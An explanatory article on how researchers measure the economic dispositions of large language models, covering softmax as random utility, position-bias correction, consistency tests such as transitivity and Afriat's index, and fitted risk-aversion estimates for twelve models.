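# The economic and strategic dispositions of large language models

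## Language models as economic agents

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People now delegate economic decisions to these programs as well as writing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiation, the analysis behind lending, and advice to households on saving. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) adds a plan by the bank JPMorgan Chase to have AI decide how it votes as a shareholder. Such decisions involve trade-offs, for instance between return and risk, or between money now and money later. The person giving the instructions often doesn't specify how to make these trade-offs, so the model decides. A *disposition* is a repeatable tendency in the model's choices in such cases.

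A manager might ask a model for "a sensible investment plan" for her company's spare cash without saying how much risk is acceptable. Buchanan and Foster use a very similar choice. Option A has an expected return of 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. (The standard deviation measures how widely the yearly results scatter around their average.) If the manager had asked for the highest expected return whatever the risk, recommending A would be a mistake. Because she did not, the ranking depends on how much a bad year matters, and any plan the model recommends will reflect an attitude to risk that the model supplied.

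### From prompt to choice

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It runs the tokens of the prompt through a large network of numerical weights and computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

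Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose the manager offers the two plans and asks for the letter A or B only, and the logits are 2 for A and 1 for B, with everything else negligible. The model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always A. Temperature changes how often the model departs from its ranking of the two plans, but not the ranking itself. Experimental results at temperature zero therefore don't show whether the model leans strongly or weakly toward A, since a logit gap of 5 and a gap of 0.1 both give A every time.

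Buchanan and Foster require one-token answers so that they can read the logits directly on models with public weights. They liken these answers to fast, intuitive human judgement rather than to deliberation. A real investment plan is hundreds of tokens long, and many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The model still generates each token in the same way, but by the time it recommends a plan, its input includes its own earlier sentences. Experimenters therefore have to check whether a tendency that appears in one-letter answers is weaker or stronger in a full plan, as it might be.

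The weights come from training. In *pre-training*, developers adjust them until the network predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts an already trained model's weights towards a chosen behaviour, for example by having it learn from good answers that people wrote as examples. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings and then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The finished model will produce plans even though nobody had to decide, at any of these stages, how much risk a sensible plan carries.

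### Homo silicus

Much of the experimental work grew out of attempts to use language models as stand-ins for people. Economists have long deduced what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary and perfectly rational person, would do with a given budget and preferences. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) proposes a computational counterpart, *Homo silicus*. The researcher describes a budget and preferences to a language model in plain words, then runs the model to see how it behaves. Horton's argument starts from the training text, in which many people discuss what to buy, how to bargain and whether to take a job. Developers also design the models to respond much as a person would. The researcher can create different subjects from one model by adding a line to the prompt, such as "You only care about fairness between players". All of Horton's experiments together cost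 about $50 to run.

One of them, a good example of the method, copies a study of *status quo bias*, the tendency to stick with whatever is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students. In one decision, a highway safety commission has to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads, and the student picks a split: 70-30, 60-40, 50-50 or 30-70, with the share for cars first. The neutral version lists the four splits. In the other versions, one split is current policy, so the options become keeping the present budget or moving some percentage of it from one programme to the other. The possible outcomes are the same in every version, so under the standard theory of rational choice the wording should make no difference.

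Presenting a split as current policy made a large difference. In the neutral version, 18% of students chose the 70-30 split, compared with 52% when it was current policy and 16% when a different split was. The groups were small (the 18% is 5 students out of 28), but the finding has since been replicated. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, put the budget question to two online samples of just over 300 Americans each and again found a clear bias. The bias was stronger for this question than for the other three decisions they tested, one of which, the colour of a new car, showed little or no bias.

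Horton gave the same problem to text-davinci-003, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that he tested. The model's answers on their own varied much less than those of a group of students would, so he created 100 agents, each with a randomly drawn opinion about the importance of car and highway safety. Each agent answered all five versions of the question, for a total of 500 answers. A person who saw the same question five times would probably notice and try to be consistent. The model could not, because it received each question separately, with no record of the others. In the neutral version, the agents mostly chose 50-50, and none chose 60-40. But every split, including 60-40, became the most popular choice when it was presented as current policy.

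In February 2026, Horton published a thorough revision with new co-authors Filippas and Manning. It repeats the status-quo experiment with 24 agents, four framings and five models, and uses regression to estimate how much labeling an option as the status quo increases agents' tendency to choose it. The effect was positive in every model, with the largest coefficient for GPT-4 (0.931) and the smallest for GPT-4o (0.316). OpenAI released those two models about a year apart, and both are now old.

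The revision, which also includes experiments on fairness and hiring, describes Homo silicus as a flexible way to run a theory. The theory specifies what an agent cares about, the prompt puts that into words, and the model works out what follows, even in situations nobody has written equations for. On this view, simulations are good for piloting a study or finding a hypothesis worth testing, but firm conclusions about people still require data from people.

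The models may simply be reciting experiments from their training data. In 2023 Horton tested this by asking the model what share of subjects had chosen one of the two options in four games from a well-known study. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, while the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. The model could not recite those numbers, but it might still have learned the general idea of status quo bias from the many texts that describe it. The revised paper argues that such memory is not always a flaw, since a student who has memorised a concept can apply it to new cases. That is fair, but such memory is still a problem for anyone hoping to discover something new about people. It hardly matters to the manager, because a model that steers her towards her existing allocation has the same effect on her money whether or not it learned the habit from a textbook.

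### Imitating people and deciding

Experiments like these can show how well a model imitates people, or what the model itself does when it decides or advises. Horton was interested in the first question and described his proposal as an indirect way to study humans. Fish and colleagues take up the second and study models "as economic agents in their own right". The same result can be judged differently depending on the question. A model whose choices were unaffected by the status-quo label would be a poor simulation of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students but quite possibly a better adviser on budgets.

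Language models imitate human subjects with mixed success. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several regularities in how groups of people revise their beliefs, but that simulated data could not replace human data, especially for estimating the size of an effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes sharply between exploratory use of simulated subjects and methods that come with calibration guarantees. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that human answers tend to form several clusters, as if from distinct types of people, while a model's answers usually form one. The paper also notes that training after the pre-training stage can move a model's answers away from the human distribution. This is unsurprising, because human feedback rewards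 the answers people like to receive, and someone who would gamble her own savings may still rate cautious advice highly.

A further experiment in the revised Horton paper shows that changing one line of the prompt can switch a model between imitating people and making its own decisions, with no change to its weights. The experiment builds on work by the economist Ryan Oprea and has models value various chances of winning or losing $50. People typically overvalue a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model showed this pattern most clearly when the prompt described them as "very bad at math". When the prompt did not mention mathematical ability, they mostly answered with the expected value, which is the probability multiplied by $50.

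This reference is about what a model does when it decides or advises, whether or not a person would have done the same. The manager with spare cash is using the model in this way, rather than asking it to play the part of a person.

### Preference, utility and tilt

A model asked about its attitude to risk can write a balanced paragraph on the merits of diversification. Economists give little weight to such statements, whether they come from people or programs, and look at choices instead. A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from what the chooser picks. If a model recommends the safer of two plans to a manager nine times out of ten, and keeps doing so when she rewords the question or swaps the order of the options, it has revealed a preference for the safer plan.

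A single recommendation is not enough to establish a model's preference, since it might be due to random sampling. Incompetence can also look like a preference. If a model can't find the highest-return plan when asked to, its choice of a lower-return plan is not evidence that it prefers caution. Fish and colleagues address both problems in their tests of open-ended trade-offs. The main result of each test is a *litmus score*, which measures how the model trades one objective against another. They also report a reliability score, which measures how coherent the model's choices are, and a competency score, which measures how well it does on a similar task with a single clear goal.

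A *utility function* condenses a set of preferences into a formula that scores the options, so that the higher-scoring one is the one chosen. A common textbook formula for investments is

score = expected return − k × variance

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation and k expresses how much the chooser dislikes risk. Option A scores 0.05 − 0.01k and option B scores 0.12 − 0.04k. The two are equal when k is about 2.3. Any chooser with a higher k takes the safe plan, and any chooser with a lower k takes the risky one. The formula describes a pattern of choice and does not imply that the chooser feels anything about money.

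Real choices are less consistent than this, so economists often use *random utility*, which *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes as a systematic part plus an error term. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule has exactly this form, with the logit as the systematic part and the temperature setting the size of the noise. This result lets researchers describe language models in terms of utility, but it does not guarantee that a model's logits stay the same when the wording of a question changes.

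A *tilt* is a disposition described by its direction and size relative to a benchmark. Suppose a model picks the safer plan 60% of the time, human investors pick it 70% of the time, and a chooser who cares only about expected return never picks it. The model is very cautious compared with the return-maximiser but slightly bold compared with the investors. A manager therefore can't use a label such as "risk-averse" or "reckless" without knowing which benchmark it refers to.

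Published results depend on the benchmark used. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with human participants in a series of lottery games. Both models chose more cautiously than the people did, though o1-mini came closer to them. This result does not show whether either model was too cautious for a company that wants to maximise profit. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) compared the models of their day with both human behaviour and perfect rationality, and found that the models fully matched neither. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but that advanced models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

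Sometimes the standards contradict each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating, some researchers count betrayal as good play because it is rational, while others count cooperation as good play. Fish and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason to record what a model does without grading it. A human benchmark also depends on the particular people tested. More than three-quarters of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's subjects were first-year MBA students, and they answered hypothetical questions for no pay.

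Tilts also vary between models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, differ on the status-quo question. Most published tests cover models older than those in use in December 2026, so a figure for a tilt should be given with the benchmark and the model's name and date.

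## Whether the choices are consistent enough to count as preferences

A model's recommendations reveal a preference only if they stay the same when the question changes slightly. If the model recommends whichever plan a manager lists first, the manager learns nothing about its attitude to risk. Economists have long had tests for whether a pattern of choices could come from one stable set of preferences, and researchers now apply them to language models.

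### From logits to utility

The softmax rule has the form of a random utility model, and Buchanan and Foster prove it by describing another way to choose a token. Take the logit uᵢ of each token and add some noise, scaled by the temperature τ:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

εᵢ is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chosen token is the one with the highest total.

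Token i is chosen if the noise of every other token j is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. The probability that a Gumbel draw is below z is exp(−exp(−z)). For a fixed εᵢ, the probability that token i is chosen is the product of these probabilities over all the other tokens. Averaging that product over εᵢ gives exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ), which is the softmax formula.

The economist Daniel McFadden set out this version of the random utility model, the conditional logit, in 1972 to study people, whose utilities can't be observed directly. If 73 out of 100 shoppers pick one brand over another, an economist can infer a utility gap of 1, but only by assuming a particular distribution for the noise. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can run the prompt once and read the gap. The sampling rule fixes the distribution of the noise, so the researcher doesn't have to assume one.

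Companies that keep their weights private usually hide the logits too, so for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Buchanan and Foster had to ask each question 20 to 50 times and estimate the logit gap from the answers. This works less well for strong preferences. With a gap of 5 in favor of A, the model answers A more than 99% of the time, so 20 answers will usually all be A whether the gap is 5 or 10.

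The theorem alone doesn't show that a model has preferences, because even a network with random weights ranks the options within a single prompt. What matters is whether the ranking carries over to other prompts. Buchanan and Foster express this by splitting the logit into parts:

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ

V is the value of the option, κ (kappa) measures how strongly value moves the logits, and ζ (zeta) is a constant that shifts every logit in the prompt equally, so it cancels out when options are compared. V can be treated as a preference only if a plan's V stays the same when the plan moves down the list or is listed with different alternatives, which has to be tested empirically.

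### Correcting for position

Many models favour an option because of its place or label. Buchanan and Foster deal with this by showing each menu twice, with the two plans swapped between the labels A and B. They then compute

corrected gap = ½ × (gap in the original layout − gap in the swapped layout)

where each gap is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose the gap is 1.5 when the cautious plan is A, and −0.5 when the bold plan is A. The corrected gap is 1.0 in favour of the cautious plan, and the remaining 0.5 is a bonus for being A. Without the correction, the model would seem to favour the cautious plan 82% of the time in one layout and 62% in the other. The corrected figure is 73%.

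The method assumes that the bonus is the same in both layouts of a menu. The bonus can differ between menus, and it varied a good deal with the plans on offer. Swapping can't separate a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward first place, since A always comes first. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference in the results.

### Six tests

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026. Seven have public weights and come from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The other five are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All twelve answered with a single token and no reasoning. They are all behind the best models of December 2026. The menus combined 170 investment plans, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. A perfect score on every test is 1.

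| Test | Example of passing | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Asked for A or B, the model answers A or B and nothing else | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 (several models) |
| Reflexivity | Two identical plans get equal probability | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | A plan with a higher return and less risk beats its rival | 1.000 | 1.000 |
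| Transitivity | If plan X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 (four models) |
| Continuity | As a poor plan gradually turns into a good one, it passes through a tie with a plan ranked in between | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third plan leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

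The perfect scores for monotonicity are reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because one plan is better on both numbers and the model only has to give that plan the higher probability.

Transitivity is a harder test. A chooser fails it if it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. It will then pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the plan it started with, which economists call a money pump. Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but their own table shows 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, or a cycle in one of every seven scorable sets of three plans. Some of those cycles may be sampling noise, because with only 25 answers for each comparison, two nearly tied plans can easily come out in the wrong order.

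The reflexivity scores look very poor. A score near zero means that when both options are the same plan, the model almost always picks the same letter. By itself this is harmless, because the manager gets the same plan either way. The main text of the paper makes the stronger claim that models show this bias only when the plans are identical.

In the appendix, Buchanan and Foster counted how often each of the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both layouts of a menu, which means position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one plan was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% of the time when the two plans were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility function. When a model is nearly indifferent, it loses little by that function if position decides. The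 manager could still lose a lot, because two plans that are equal for the model may be very different for her.

### Stable rankings with unstable strength

The low scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives are compatible with the softmax formula. Within one prompt, the odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), which doesn't depend on the logit of a third option. But adding a third plan changes the prompt, so the network recomputes all the logits, and the gap between those for A and B can change.

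Suppose the gap between plans A and B is 3, so the model picks A 95% of the time. The manager adds a third plan that is plainly worse than both, and the gap drops to 1. The model now picks A in 73% of the answers that name one of the original plans. A still ranks first, so at temperature zero the manager wouldn't notice any change. If the gap had started at 0.5, the same drop of 2 would have reversed it, and the model would now favour B. A model can therefore pass the ranking tests almost perfectly even though the strength of its preference shifts. At temperature zero, such a shift changes the answer only when the plans start close together. At any higher temperature, it also changes how often the model picks each plan.

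The scores correspond to quite large movements. If a shift changes the logarithm of the odds by D, the score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)). Gemma 4's 0.122 corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 15, and GPT-4o's 0.301 to a factor of nearly 6. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 corresponds to a change of only 17%. (These are rough conversions, since each score is an average over many menus.)

Llama 3.1 8B's independence score doesn't show that it has the most stable preferences of the twelve models, because the test partly measures how strongly a model reacts to anything at all. An extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term held fixed, adds 0.039 to Llama's logit, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. When all of a model's gaps are tiny, shifts in those gaps tend to be tiny too, so a model with weak preferences scores well. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning experiments support this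 explanation, since quadrupling the target for κ while keeping the same target preference cut the independence score from 0.95 to 0.50. Decisiveness doesn't fully explain the scores, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also very decisive and scored 0.802.

### The budget-line test

An older test of consistency needs no logits and no assumptions about noise. The chooser gets a budget and decides how much of each of two goods to buy, then repeats this choice many times at different prices.

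Suppose a shopper spends a budget of 100 points each day. On Monday meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket would have cost only 80 points, but she didn't choose it, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. At Tuesday's prices, the same reasoning shows that she prefers Tuesday's. No utility function in which more is better can produce both choices.

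The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices obeys the axiom if and only if it could have been produced by a utility function that is continuous, concave, and rising with the amount of each good. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures how closely a set of choices obeys the axiom. It is the largest fraction to which every budget can be scaled down while still removing the contradictions. The shopper scores 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget.

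Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues repeated each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions, and gave the same tasks to a sample of 347 Americans.

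GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 on the four versions, and the people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. In each version, between 81 and 95 of the model's 100 runs contained no contradiction. The test could detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random broke the axiom. Neither raising the temperature nor telling the model to act as an old person, a child or a college graduate made a real difference to the scores.

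These numbers are impressive for a 2023 model, but a program that always spends half its points on each good would do just as well. It would score a perfect 1 and buy less of whatever becomes more expensive, which was Chen and colleagues' extra check. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted to prices more strongly than that, so it wasn't following exactly this rule. Still, a high score shows that the choices fit some utility function, which can be extremely crude. The test is also easier with only two goods. As Chen and colleagues note, comparing baskets in pairs is then as good as checking longer chains, so the test doesn't check for the long cycles that could appear with more goods.

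GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices became much less consistent when the presentation changed. When Chen and colleagues rewrote prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", keeping the budgets the same, the average consistency scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When the model had to pick from eleven ready-made baskets, the scores were between 0.780 and 0.908. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. With the rewritten prices, the model tended to give more money to the stranger as giving became more expensive, or more to itself as keeping became more expensive, a pattern that is hard to explain as any sort of preference. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format was unfamiliar.

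GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, but *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the budget test on newer models from four families, again with 25 decisions and 100 simulated subjects. GPT and DeepSeek scored above human subjects, while Llama and Qwen scored lower, roughly in the human range. Chen and colleagues' main result therefore held for some newer models but isn't a general property of language models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the method to moral questions. The models answered the same survey several times with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers, and Afriat's index measured how consistent their choices were.

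*Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that the index can equal 1 even when the axiom fails, if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. The paper also recommends keeping a model in one role throughout a batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was "a human decision maker", so their scores describe a model playing a person rather than one advising the manager.

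### Beliefs and preferences

A model can rank investment plans consistently and still choose differently when one question describes an outcome as a gain and another describes the same outcome as a loss. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin, tests for this with a classic pair of questions from psychology.

In one question, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cares only about the money they end up with should answer both questions the same way. Most people take the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5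 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the safe option in both cases in every run.

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models sixteen questions of this type. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and were released between 2022 and 2024. The researchers tested a large model from each family, a smaller one from about the same period, and an older one. Six questions concern preferences, such as dislike of losses or of unknown odds. The other ten concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake), or neither. For the preference questions, rational means consistent with expected utility theory, in which a chooser weighs each final outcome by its probability.

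Across all four families, moving from an older model to a newer large one raised the chance of a rational answer by 41 percentage points on questions about beliefs and lowered it by 23 points on questions about preferences. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On preferences, Claude 3 Opus was mostly human-like on four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one.

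There are only six preference questions, and the pattern is uneven across them. GPT-4 gave the rational answer in every run of the questions on dislike of losses and on impatience. The comparison by size is also unreliable for OpenAI, because it treats GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o came out later and scores slightly higher on the general-knowledge benchmark the paper reports. All sixteen questions draw on well-known research, and the correct answers to the belief questions appear in textbooks, so a larger model may simply remember more of those answers.

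Two further chart-based tasks help with this last problem, because the models can't have memorised the forecasts. In one, a model looks at a chart of 40 past values of a randomly generated series and predicts the next ones. People tend to expect the latest value to persist more than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the persistence about right, which fits the result for beliefs. But these three large models also made the human mistake when they had to predict five steps ahead. Giving them the formula behind the series made their short-term forecasts worse, although it had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

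The other task tests preferences. The models saw price charts for 1,000 real stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People put more into stocks whose most eye-catching daily movements were gains. Bini and colleagues report that the large models behaved more like people than the small ones did, and most of the differences between them fit that claim. The absolute effects are less convincing. The paper's coefficients for its main measure of eye-catching gains, added together, imply that only Claude 3 Opus invested more in such stocks. The effect was close to zero for GPT-4 and slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The claim about beliefs therefore has better support than the claim about preferences, and the paper tests neither on models released after 2024.

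### Whether wording explains the results

All of these results come from particular prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models vary with the prompt, model, version and subject area. A sceptic could go further and argue that the models have no preferences and only react to phrasing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores fell sharply after a trivial change to the price format, which is good evidence for that view.

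Buchanan and Foster checked how much wording affected their own tests. They gave the seven open-weight models the same menus in the original wording, in a terse table-like format, and with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". Monotonicity was perfect in all 21 combinations of model and wording, and transitivity never fell below 0.89. Rankings this consistent would be hard to explain if the models were only reacting to phrasing.

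Every model was averse to risk under every wording, but the size of that aversion was much less stable. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of 60 in the table-like version, to almost nothing, while Gemma 4's barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B had the best scores for reflexivity and independence, yet its logits respond so weakly to the plans that a change of wording can easily outweigh the plans' effect. Changing the menus mattered far less. Randomly drawn menus moved no model's estimate by more than about 12%.

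Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before answering, and the position bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect as adding about 4.5 percentage points to an option's expected return without reasoning, and about 14 with it. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias changed direction, towards the second option. These models have at most nine billion parameters and were following an instruction to reason step by step, so the result is weak evidence about today's large models, which have had extensive training in reasoning.

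In Bini and colleagues' experiments, telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers about preferences by only about four percentage points. So changing the format of a problem can affect models' choices far more than explicitly asking them to choose differently.

### Newer models and choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About half of them reasoned before answering. Each model picked one of two tasks and then had to start work on it, so its choice had a limited consequence. The tasks were answering questions from the website Quora or doing professional work, such as an accountant's or estate agent's.

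Wang and colleagues measured consistency by the chance that three randomly chosen tasks form a cycle. On the Quora questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, and the correlation between capability and the log of this chance was −0.67. Preferences also became stronger with capability. Some look like ordinary economic preferences about effort. When offered a short job or one twice as long, models usually chose the short one more often for dull work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference also grew with capability.

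Position bias complicates the finding about cycles. Wang and colleagues randomised which task came first, but they counted cycles in the raw choices, without the correction that Buchanan and Foster use. A model that always picked the first task would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three by chance. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened slightly, to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with thirteen models left.

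Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all twenty models because, they argue, a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is right for someone relying on a single answer, but the cause affects what one can do about the problem. If the manager suspects position bias, she can ask twice with the plans swapped and distrust any recommendation that changes. Swapping the order won't help if the model really ranks three plans in a circle.

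Decisions also depend on beliefs, so a model with steady preferences can still make a strange choice if it holds a strange belief. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate beliefs from preferences in medical cases. They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease, and separately ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. From many such answers, they estimate how much weight the model gives each kind of error. For example, a model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should, if it can't defer, diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 20%. They measure consistency by how often the model's decisions match those implied by its own probabilities and the estimated weights.

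Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and found substantial but imperfect consistency. Asking for the probabilities in other ways did not change the results significantly, which is some further evidence against the sceptic. When asked directly how they weighed the different errors, all of the models struggled to describe the weighting that best explained their own decisions.

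## Attitudes to risk

If a model recommends the same plan regardless of the order in which the options are listed, it has a ranking, but that doesn't show whether the ranking is cautious or bold. Economists measure attitudes to risk by fitting a formula to many choices and interpreting its parameters. A common formula for investment plans is mean-variance utility. For gambles, economists often use prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently.

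### A formula for investment plans

Buchanan and Foster assume a chooser who values a return of x at x − βx². When β is positive, each extra point of return adds less value than the one before. A year ten points below average therefore costs more than a year ten points above average brings in. Averaging over all the possible returns gives the value of a plan:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A chooser with β = 0 considers only the expected return, one with a positive β is risk-averse, and one with a negative β is risk-seeking. Apart from the μ² term, this is the textbook formula, expected return − k × variance, with returns in percentage points instead of fractions (5 instead of 0.05), so a β of 0.007 corresponds to a k of 0.7.

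A useful benchmark for β is its value for an investor who reinvests everything for many years and wants the fastest long-run growth. This investor should maximise the average of log(1 + r), where r is the yearly return as a fraction. For small r, this is about r − r²/2, which in percentage points is the formula above with β = 0.005. The investor is risk averse only because large losses slow down compounding.

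To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster regress the position-corrected logit gap for each pair of plans on the differences between the plans in μ and in σ² + μ². The coefficient on μ is the model's κ, or decisiveness. Dividing the other coefficient by κ and reversing its sign gives β. A hesitant model and a decisive one can therefore have the same β. Buchanan and Foster exclude pairs in which one plan has both a higher return and less risk, since those involve no trade-off.

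### Twelve models and one pair of plans

All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. These differences are large enough to change the advice. For example, if a safe plan has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky plan has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, the term σ² + μ² is 136 for the safe plan and 1,369 for the risky one.

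GPT-4o has a β of 0.007, so its score is 6 − 0.95 = 5.05 for the safe plan and 12 − 9.58 = 2.42 for the risky one. GPT-4o mini has a β of 0.004, so its score is 5.46 for the safe plan and 6.52 for the risky one. The manager would therefore get opposite advice from two models made by the same company, with GPT-4o favouring the safe plan and GPT-4o mini the risky one. The plans tie at a β of 0.0049, and some of the twelve models have a β above that value while others have one below it.

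| Model | β | Plan with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | Safe |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | Safe |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | Safe |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | Safe |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | Close to a tie |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | Close to a tie |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | Risky |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | Risky |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | Risky |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | Risky |
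| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | Risky |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | Risky |

The last column is a prediction from the fitted formula, and the models don't always match it. With κ estimates of 0.381 for GPT-4o and 0.488 for GPT-4o mini, the formula predicts that at temperature 1 GPT-4o recommends the safe plan about 73% of the time and GPT-4o mini recommends the risky one about 63% of the time. If the manager asked each model once, they would make the same recommendation in about 44% of cases.

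A risk-averse model may still often recommend the riskier plan if the extra expected return is large enough. Buchanan and Foster's options A and B have expected returns of 5% and 12%, and they tie at a β of 0.017. All twelve models are risk averse, but their estimated β values are below 0.017, so the formula predicts that they will all recommend B, the riskier plan.

No people took this test, so the result can't show whether the models are more cautious than people. The test's only benchmark is a chooser who maximises expected return. Another possible benchmark is the growth-seeking investor. Eight of the twelve models have a β of about 0.005 or less, which makes them roughly as cautious as that investor or less so.

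The models' order in the table also depends on the wording of the question. Ministral 3, the most cautious model, fell from 0.011 to 0.004 in the version with neutral synonyms, enough to switch it from the safe plan to the risky one in the worked example. Gemma 4, one of the steadiest models, rose from 0.0045 to 0.0050 with the same change, just enough to switch it from the risky plan to the safe one.

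When four small models explained their reasoning before answering, the estimate fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 and rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. All four models stayed risk averse.

### Seeing a danger and acting on it

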